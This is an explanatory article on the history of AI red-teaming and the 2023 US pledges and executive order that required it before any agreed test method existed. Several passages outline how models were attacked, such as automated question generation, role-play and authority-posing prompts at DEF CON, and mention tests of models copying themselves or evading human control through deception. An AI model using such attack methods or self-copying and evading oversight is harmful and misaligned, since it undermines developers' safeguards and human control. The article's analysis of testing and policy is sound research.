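# Legal and regulatory mandates for AI red-teaming written before any agreed method existed

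## What red-teaming meant before governments asked for it

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or do harm. In July 2023, governments began asking developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to red-team their models, first through voluntary pledges and later through orders and laws. Nobody had agreed on how to carry out such a test on an AI model or what result would count as a pass.

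Red-teaming still had no agreed method in late 2024. That December the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from universities, government and companies to discuss AI testing. CSET (2025) reported that the participants acknowledged there were no best practices for red-teaming. A month later, Microsoft staff who had tested more than 100 of the company's AI products wrote in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that there were still "many open questions about how red teaming operations should be conducted".

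### From war games to computer networks

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military was using the term formally by the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). A red team played the enemy to find weak points in its own side's defence before a real enemy did.

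Computer security adopted the practice in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, began sending red teams against classified computer systems. In the 1990s, specialists who did similar work for other organisations were called "tiger teams". Over the following decades the field settled on a procedure, which *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes. Before an exercise, the red team and its host write down rules of engagement: the scope, the red lines, the legal protection for the testers and how they will report their findings. They also choose a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The team then imitates that attacker.

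Success is fairly clear in this setting because the team either gets into the network or reaches the file it was after, or it doesn't. The weakness is often an isolated mistake, such as a misconfigured access control, and a small change to the code often fixes it. Even so, a failed attack does not show that the system has no weaknesses.

### Why a language model is a different target

A large language model takes in text and produces text, and most attacks on one are just text that someone types. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker usually has no locked file to reach, so somebody has to decide whether the answer itself is a failure.

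That decision depends on context. The same description of how fraudsters build a fake bank website can help a criminal or train bank staff. OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its assessment of harmful content did not consider the context of use. Research test sets have the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts that another team had written as examples of forbidden requests. Some were as mild as asking how adult websites charge their subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly breach OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

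The range of possible inputs has no limit. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a 2022 study at the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues wrote that "the space of possible harms is unknown and unbounded". Their models had been trained partly on Python code, yet the researchers saw nobody try to obtain a harmful program in almost 39,000 attacks.

Results also depend on chance. Most systems choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next. If the forbidden answer has probability *p* on a single try, the probability of seeing it at least once in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 1%, the probability of seeing it at least once in 392 tries is about 98%.

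Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, in principle the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden result. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many studies instead count the share of *requests* on which at least one attempt worked, a figure that anyone can raise by trying more often. In one study they re-examined, one attack method collected 392 responses per request and a rival method collected one. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively, and concluded that the first method worked better. Repetition may explain much of such gaps. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from 2023, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, 83% of the requests got a forbidden answer at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model,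 though a different judge decided which answers counted as forbidden.

Sinha and colleagues argue that these differences don't call for a separate discipline. They want AI red-teaming to become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, because real attackers go for the weakest link, whether that is the model or the software around it. They grant that AI models fail in unpredictable ways and often have flaws with no known fix, but computer processors have had unfixable flaws too. They also cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a planning stage before the attack. Opponents answer that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues have the better case on procedure, since a team testing a language model can still write down its scope and threat model first. But testers also have to decide which answers count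 as harmful, and network security has no procedure for that.

### Three early exercises

AI researchers adopted the term "red-teaming" well before they had a procedure for it. OpenAI's definition, a "structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" by people who adopt an attacker's mindset, goes back to a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, and nearly the same phrase later appeared in the US executive order of October 2023. The definition describes an attitude but doesn't specify a method. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, notes that even "adversarial" can mean either imitating a malicious person or only putting a model under unusual strain. Three exercises from 2022 and early 2023 show how much practice varied. The models they tested are long out of date, but these exercises were the precedents when the first government requests arrived.

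In February 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a test with no human attackers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one copy of a large model to write questions, put them to a chatbot built on the same model, and used a smaller model to classify each reply as offensive or not. The method needed access only to the chatbot's replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers then trained the questioning model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply, and the rate rose above 40%. By then, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The higher rate came from a narrower search that repeatedly exploited one weakness. Perez and colleagues also warned that a flawed classifier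 would miss whole types of failure. *GPT-Red* (2026) takes the approach much further, describing automated red-teaming through self-play at scale.

At Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 American crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in a chat window. Conversations usually lasted four turns or fewer. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five attacks and could finish at least two sets an hour, or six minutes or less per attack. The models came in three sizes with different safety measures, and the crowdworkers did not know which one they were attacking. The exercise produced 38,961 attacks, and Anthropic released the data.

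Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined, calling it a complex and subjective concept. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and three reviewers then re-rated 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32, and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no. The main result also depended on the measure used. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger according to an automated harmlessness score, but size made no clear difference in the workers' own ratings. Anthropic's staff also knew of successful attacks missing from the data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues listed open questions for the field, including who should do the red-teaming and "What constitutes a successful red team attempt?"

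From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Their fields included chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. They tested early versions with few safeguards and later versions with some of the planned ones. OpenAI started from a guess about the riskiest areas, had the experts test those, and adjusted as it went. It published the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. The results were mostly descriptions and examples, which OpenAI itself called cherry-picked; counts of forbidden answers came from separate automated tests. Feffer and colleagues found that developers usually disclosed the cost of crowdworker exercises but not of expert ones, so the effort behind the GPT-4 findings is hard to judge. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical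 Report*, OpenAI said it was moving to clearer terms than "red team", partly to avoid "false assurances".

### What a test requirement has to settle

The term "red-teaming" covered an automated run of half a million questions, a six-minute chat by a crowdworker and months of consultation with chemists. A mandate, meaning any government text, binding or voluntary, that calls for testing, would let a developer choose among these unless it settled seven points. All seven appear in some form in the question bank that Feffer and colleagues drew up for planning red-teaming exercises.

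1. The object tested. This can be the bare model, the model with its safeguards, or the finished product with its filters and connected software. The launch version of GPT-4 refused requests that an early version had answered.
2. The threat model. A bored teenager with a chat window and a state laboratory with its own copy of the model call for different tests.
3. The testers, meaning both their expertise and who pays them. Anthropic could not be sure that its crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell whether a drug recipe was any good.
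4. Access: a chat window, a version without safeguards, or the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.
5. Effort, in hours, attempts, money or computing power. A success rate means little without the number of tries behind it.
6. The measure of success. Somebody has to say which answers count, who or what judges them, and what rate is tolerable. The matter was still open enough in November 2026 for a paper with the title *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026).
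7. What follows from a failure. The developer might have to repair the model, test again, delay the release or inform someone. Red-teaming by itself only measures security, as CSET notes, and a text that stops at the test requires no improvement.

The sixth point is harder than it looks, because judges make mistakes that an overall accuracy figure can hide. Suppose a model truly fails on a share *α* of requests. A judge that catches a share *t* of the real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the acceptable answers will on average report a failure rate of *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable answers, so it reports a failure rate of 46%. On the second, it catches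 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 60%. A regulator comparing the two figures would wrongly conclude that the first model was safer.

### Two kinds of test, three kinds of duty

The word also covers two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what harmful tasks a model can do when testers draw out its full ability. A safeguard test checks whether a model's refusals and filters withstand attempts to get past them. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 included both. In a capability evaluation, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. Trying to get illicit advice from a version trained to refuse is a safeguard test.

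A refusal is the result a developer hopes for in a safeguard test, but in a capability evaluation it hides the ability that testers want to measure. Capability testers therefore prefer a version without safeguards, and they use prompting, tools or further training to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A breach of the safeguards can also turn out to be harmless. Some of the home addresses that Anthropic's crowdworkers extracted, for example, appeared to be made up. CSET found that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, and suggested that tests of guardrails should always include an unguarded version for comparison. Without one, a low failure rate could mean that the guardrails work or that the model never had the ability.

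Duties to test, to report the results to the government, and to publish them can likewise be imposed separately. A duty to report alone covers only the tests a developer chose to run, so a developer that ran none has nothing to report. With only a duty to test, nobody outside the company can check the work.

Before 2023, companies chose whether to publish what their red teams found, and Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations had strong incentives not to. The findings could be embarrassing, and publishing them could be unsafe, since the attack data that Anthropic released could also help someone train a more harmful model. A government may have good grounds to demand a report without a public version, particularly for findings about weapons.

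## The 2023 pledges to the White House and how companies kept them

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the first of which was to red-team their models. Eight more companies signed a revised version that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. The firm added that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has sometimes treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice and could do so if a company broke these commitments.

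### What the companies promised to test

The July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Its signatories promised both internal and external red-teaming, with "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making it easier to develop or acquire a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
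- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The same paragraph describes the evaluation of models, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The companies therefore also promised to advance the research and to develop "a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", which meant they had agreed to use a method they still had to invent. The pledge described the state of the field accurately, but it left each company to write the standard for judging its own promise.

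The July text settled little on the seven points that a test requirement has to cover.

| Point | What the July text settled | What it left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | "Models or systems" | Which of the two, and which version |
| Threat model | Five areas of risk | Who the attacker is and what they can do |
| Testers | Staff and outsiders, including independent experts | How many, who chooses them and who pays |
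| Access | Nothing | Whether outsiders get a chat window, an unguarded version or the weights |
| Effort | "Significant attention" | Hours, attempts and budget |
| Measure of success | Nothing | Which answers count as failures and what rate is tolerable |
| What follows from a failure | Nothing | Whether to repair, delay or release anyway |

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, identified the last of these gaps. The commitments did not require a company to brief its senior managers on the red team's results before they decided on a release, or to let outside experts test the version it was about to release rather than an earlier one that might still change. A company could hire biologists to red-team an early version, disregard their findings, release a different version and still comply with the letter of the first commitment.

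The companies pledged to disclose their red-teaming procedures and, under a separate commitment on public reporting, to publish the results of adversarial tests they ran to judge whether a model was fit for release. They could withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. They made no firm commitment to report results to the government, promising only to "work toward" sharing information with governments and one another. A company that found its model could help someone make a weapon could therefore have good reason to withhold that finding from the public, with no clear obligation to share it with anyone else.

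### Which models the pledges covered

The July commitments on particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded every future model no more capable than GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023).

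In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text for the second group of companies, changed the scope to cover models more powerful than each signatory's own most advanced model.

Suppose a model's overall power could be measured on a single scale, with GPT-4 at 100 and no released model above it. A company whose best model is at 60 builds a new one at 80. The July wording doesn't require the company to red-team the new model, because 80 is below 100, but the September wording does, because 80 is above 60. If the company then releases a cheaper model at 70, neither version covers it, however many people use it. A developer well behind GPT-4 could have signed the July text without having to test anything it was likely to release soon, so the change mattered for the companies that joined in September.

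Neither text specified a scale for measuring power, and "overall more powerful" is hard to apply to a model that is better than its rival at coding but worse at chemistry. "Current" is also unclear. If it meant July 2023, the pledges covered every later model stronger than GPT-4. If it meant the time of each model's release, they covered only models that beat every rival on that day, and didn't apply to a model released a week after a stronger one. The July examples support the fixed date, but the wording allows both readings.

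The September text also loosened the list of risks by requiring companies to attend to the five areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for an image generator, which has little need to be tested for the ability to copy itself, but it is circular for a general model, because a company has to test for a dangerous capability to find out whether it is relevant.

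### Two thousand people and eight models at DEF CON

The best-known outside test of that summer was planned before the companies made their pledges. In May 2023 the White House announced that several AI companies would open their models to attack at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the convention, organised the August event with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, and the White House's science office helped design it. Mislove (2023) wrote for that office, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that the event was in line with the companies' new commitment to external testing.

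Participants had fifty minutes each, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. They picked challenges from a list, attacked models without being told who had made them, and submitted the answers they thought problematic. Successful submissions earned points on a leaderboard. The organisers rated getting a model to state false geography as a beginner's challenge and getting it to answer inconsistently across languages as an expert's. Participants could enter more than once. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that a Stanford student entered five times and took two of the four winning scores.

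In all, 2,244 people took part and exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models, and Scale AI built the testing platform.

The judges had trouble deciding what counted as a failure. One challenge was to make a model say that one group of people is worth less than another. A participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this qualified. Some thought the model had only described the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence and helped judge, thought it had ranked people. Cohere's head of safety, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, told CyberScoop that red-teaming for language models was "super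 poorly defined". Cohere signed the White House pledge a month later.

The organisers published a report in 2024 and released a dataset of the conversations. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary, which gives a total of more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. The most successful attacks were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Asking for a story or a role-play worked, and a user who posed as an authority could get a model to agree with something false. A user who volunteers opinions and personal details might therefore lead a model into error by accident. The models' replies were usually as harmful as what the user typed, but in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

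These findings describe chatbots in general, and a small team of specialists would have struggled to produce them. Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy official, told CyberScoop that a company can't red-team at that scale internally. But the data can't be used to determine which company's model was safer, because the organisers did not label conversations by company. The systems were not comparable anyway, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied products with extra filters. AI Village's founder, Sven Cattell, said the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like". Without labels, outsiders also can't check whether a company later fixed the problems participants found in its model.

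The share of successful submissions is not a dependable failure rate either, because participants chose their own challenges and decided which answers to submit. The event also left out much of the pledge's list of risks. The challenges that CyberScoop described included misinformation, stereotypes, stored credit card numbers and instructions for surveillance, but not biological weapons, physical systems or self-copying, which convention attendees would be poorly equipped to test.

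Mislove wrote that the event had shown that external red-teaming "can successfully be adapted at scale" to AI, though the same post said that analysis of the results was still going on. The event did show that a crowd can find many flaws quickly, but its format couldn't show whether the companies' next models were any better for it. Singh and colleagues, who observed three public red-teaming events, note that such events let the public judge only systems that companies have already built, and see public education as part of the events' value. The organisers put more weight on process and rigour in their second event, in 2024, which CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* described as a step in the right direction.

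### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on the pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original wording. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had made public by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they used the company's flagship at that date.

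The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. A company whose flagship model generated no images or audio automatically passed the indicators on marking AI-generated media, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%.

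The average score for red-teaming was 35%, and six companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce. The table also includes a related indicator from the public reporting commitment.

| Public evidence of | Companies | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming for misuse, societal risks and national security | 7 of 16 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
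| External red-teaming | 8 of 16 | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Red-teaming for every listed risk | 2 of 16 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 of 16 | Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |

The count of eight companies for external red-teaming is generous. The pledge was to red-team each major new release within scope, but for Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, the only evidence that Wang and colleagues cite is participation in the 2023 DEF CON event. Scale AI supplied the platform for that event, not a model. The other three companies were scored on flagship models released in 2024 (Command R+, Nemotron-4 340B and Stable Diffusion 3.5), which could not have been tested there. Without these four companies, the count falls to four.

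The scoring was strict in other cases. IBM had hired an outside company to red-team its Granite models, and Salesforce reported two external exercises and 19 internal ones. Neither got a point for red-teaming because they hadn't described the work in enough detail, though IBM did get the separate point for publishing red-teaming results. Each of these decisions is defensible under the criteria Wang and colleagues wrote. They had to write their own because the pledge contained none, and they ask, "How much internal or external red-teaming is desired?"

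Two scorers independently judged each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and at first they agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement, along with the uneven detail in what companies had published. The questions were yes-or-no, so if each scorer awarded points at about the final rate of 53%, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.5, about the same as for Anthropic's reviewers in 2022.

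All these scores measure only what companies disclosed, so a company that tested thoroughly and published nothing gets the same zero as one that did no testing. Wang and colleagues accept this and point out that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies had not promised to publish their evidence. That is a good defence for a company that did not disclose how it protects its model weights, but a weaker one for red-teaming, because the first commitment included a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures. A company that did not disclose how it had red-teamed a model within scope broke that commitment.

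The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with full marks for red-teaming, were already doing it in 2022. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

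### The case for the pledges

The companies signed the pledges less than three months after the May meeting at the White House, while Congress was still holding hearings and forums. Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) described the pledges as a "bridge" to government action, and the July text called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. There was still no agreed test method at the end of 2024, so a law that waited for one would have been delayed at least until then.

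The pledges may also have helped companies start work on a shared method. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose aims included standardised evaluations of capabilities and safety. Ee and O'Brien thought the launch lent weight to the commitments, but left open whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies signed further voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. By the end of that year, the forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues. They were also among the largest AI developers, so membership may have had little to do with their scores.

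The pledges' greatest strength is their list of risks. Because the text named tool use and self-copying, Wang and colleagues could report that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had each shown no public evidence of red-teaming for at least one of the two. They had no similar way to tell whether any company had red-teamed enough.

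## The 2023 executive order: reports due before the guidelines

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a set of binding instructions to federal agencies on AI. It went further on red-teaming than the July pledges by defining the term, requiring the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for the tests, and requiring the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, to collect results from companies. NIST had 270 days to write the guidelines, but Commerce had 90 days to start demanding results "based on" them.

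### What the definition settled

Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. According to the section, the testing is most often done by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods.

This definition requires only that a test be structured and look for flaws. The rest is qualified by "often" or "most often", so it describes usual practice without ruling anything out, and even adversarial methods are optional.

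The definition addresses three of the seven points a test requirement has to settle, and it leaves much open on each. The object tested is an "AI system", which under the order can be any software or hardware that runs even partly on AI. But the reporting clause covers the performance of a *model*, which the order treats as one component of a system, so a company could test either the bare model or the finished product with all its filters. Dedicated red teams usually do the testing but are not required, and they may or may not work for the developer. On the measure of success, the definition gives examples of flaws: harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse. Almost any bad answer fits that list, and the definition sets no tolerable rate for such answers.

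The threat model, the testers' access, the effort and the consequences of a failure are missing altogether.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described red-teaming more narrowly, as testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks or making it easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that tested its model only for racial bias would have red-teamed it under section 3(d), but not under the bureau's description.

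### Guidelines in July, reports in January

Section 4.1(a)(ii) was supposed to fill these gaps. It required NIST to establish guidelines, "including appropriate procedures and processes", to enable developers to red-team their models. The guidelines were meant especially for dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general models that could seriously threaten security or public health. NIST also had to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation to help provide testing environments. The section did not require developers to follow the guidelines.

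Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) required companies to report to the government the results of a model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST", and to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order |
| 26 January 2024 | Commerce sends companies a mandatory survey |
| 28 January 2024 | Deadline for Commerce to require reports (90 days) |
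| 26 July 2024 | Deadline for NIST's guidelines (270 days) |
| 11 September 2024 | Commerce publishes a proposed rule for regular reports |
| 20 January 2025 | President Donald Trump revokes the order |

The White House knew about the six-month gap, because the order includes a stopgap. Until NIST developed its guidance, a company's report had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in four areas:

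- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility of self-replication

The list resembles the one in the July pledges but omits bias, chemical weapons and radiological weapons. It also doesn't match the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model, which gives three examples of dangerous ability: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could qualify because it was good at helping people make nerve agents, yet the stopgap didn't require its developer to report tests for chemical weapons. It didn't require reports of tests for deception either. But the four areas were a minimum, and Commerce could ask for more.

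The permanent duty might have been narrower than the temporary one. Once NIST's guidance existed, the main clause covered testing "based on" that guidance, which developers were free to ignore. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* also reads the clause as a duty to report testing done under NIST's guidance. On that reading, a developer that used its own methods could have argued it had no results to report.

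Officials promised more than the reporting clause required. In a fact sheet quoted in The CyberWire's *Red teaming and standards development in President Biden's AI executive order*, the White House said that developers of dangerous models would have to share "the results of all red-team safety tests" and that the measures would ensure systems were safe before companies released them. In January 2024 Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". Carrier Management (2024), the trade outlet that carried his remarks, added that companies did not yet have to comply with a common standard for the tests. Under the reporting clause, no result counted as a fail and none could delay a release.

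### Which models the order covered

A company that hasn't tested its model may not know whether it is a dual-use foundation model, because the definition depends on how well the model performs dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to perform them. The order therefore used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second and with fast enough connections between its machines also had to report the cluster.

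A cluster at the limit of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations if it ran at its theoretical maximum, and 29 days at 40% of that speed. A company can do this calculation before training starts, but it had no way to calculate whether a model was "overall more powerful", the phrase used in the pledges. The result still depends on how the company counts operations. The proposed rule later specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A training run with 6 × 10^25 such steps would exceed the threshold under that rule, but not if each step counted as one operation.

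The threshold was also high. In September 2024, Commerce estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The order also covered companies intending to develop such a model, so they still had to report their plans. But only a finished model has red-team results, so in its first year the order may have strictly required results for few models or none. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) nevertheless announced that developers of the most powerful systems had notified the department of their red-team results. It did not name the models.

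Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, said in its comment on the proposed rule that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months (MIRI, 2024). At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model two years later with an eighth of the computing power, 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and would not have to report it. Further training, access to tools and more computing power when answering can also make a model more capable while adding little to its training compute. MIRI still considered training compute the best measure available and wanted Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

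### A survey under a law from 1950

Congress had passed no law on testing AI models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Within Commerce, this power belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. The bureau's 2025 *Supporting Statement* lists surveys on drug ingredients, flu vaccines and older types of computer chip, as well as a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment", which is probably the survey of January 2024.

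Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would need to build large AI models into their products, so the government had to know whether those models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

The passages of the Act that Commerce cited in the Federal Register let the government gather information through reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony, but they don't cover ordering a company to run a new test. This may be why the order required only reporting. The Act also forbids the government to publish this information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The order therefore created no duty to publish, and outsiders can't check what the companies reported.

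Commerce's survey evidently covered more than the four areas in the stopgap. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, gave some idea of the questions in its response to the proposed rule. According to SIIA (2024), the survey collected scores on general benchmarks and included questions about evaluations of dangerous capabilities. SIIA objected to the survey's focus on a "pause" in development or deployment, and to its treatment of outside evaluators, who in SIIA's view are not usually in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release.

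The use of a defence law drew some opposition. In January 2024 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, sued the Commerce Department for its records on AI and the Defense Production Act (*AFPF v. Dept of Commerce*, 2024). But the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, said the public comments on the later rule suggested that a court challenge to it was unlikely.

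### What two companies had to disclose

The order required companies to report red-teaming, but it did not require them to do any. Two hypothetical companies that each finish a model above the threshold in spring 2024 illustrate the difference.

Company A spends five months testing its model. Biologists work with a version without safeguards and find that novices plan a dangerous experiment better with the model than without it. Security specialists get the model to exploit 12 of 100 software flaws. Other testers give it control of simulated equipment, try to make it copy itself, and check whether it can help with chemical weapons. Company B's only test is to have one employee type 50 questions about biological weapons into the finished chatbot, which refuses all of them.

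| Area | Company A must report | Company B must report |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Novices did better with the model | 50 refusals out of 50 |
| Software vulnerabilities | 12 of 100 flaws exploited | No results |
| Influencing events through tools | Results of the equipment tests | No results |
| Self-replication | Results of the copying tests | No results |
| Chemical weapons | Nothing under the stopgap, though it tested | Nothing |

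Each company must also describe the safety measures it took, and once it does, it has complied in full. The two results aren't comparable, even though Company B's model looks safer, because Company A ran a capability evaluation on an unguarded model and Company B ran a small safeguard test on a finished product. Company B's model may be just as able to help with a weapon once someone gets past its refusals.

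### Did the duty reward testing less?

A company that runs more tests under such a duty has more to disclose. Suppose a test costs *c* and has a probability *q* of finding something alarming, which would bring official attention that costs the company *s*. The test costs *c* without a duty to report and an expected *c* + *qs* with one, while skipping it costs nothing. The extra cost is largest for the tests most likely to find a danger, which are the ones a government should want most.

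How much this matters depends mostly on *s*. The order attached no penalty to a bad result, and the law kept the results confidential, so *s* may have been small. But companies couldn't be sure of that. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo didn't say what the government might do with the answers when she announced the survey, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn US government*.

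Companies also had reasons to test apart from the order. Several of the largest had promised the White House that they would red-team their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had started before the pledges. Skipping a test could also raise questions, since an official who asked for results on software vulnerabilities and got none could ask why. There is no public evidence that any company cut back its testing because of the order, but the companies' answers are confidential, so there is little evidence either way.

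The main defence of the order is that officials needed to see what companies were already doing before they could prescribe anything better. MIRI made this case for the reporting requirements, expecting them to give a clear picture of the technology, its risks and developers' precautions. A testing requirement in January 2024 would have had to describe the test, and there was no agreed description.

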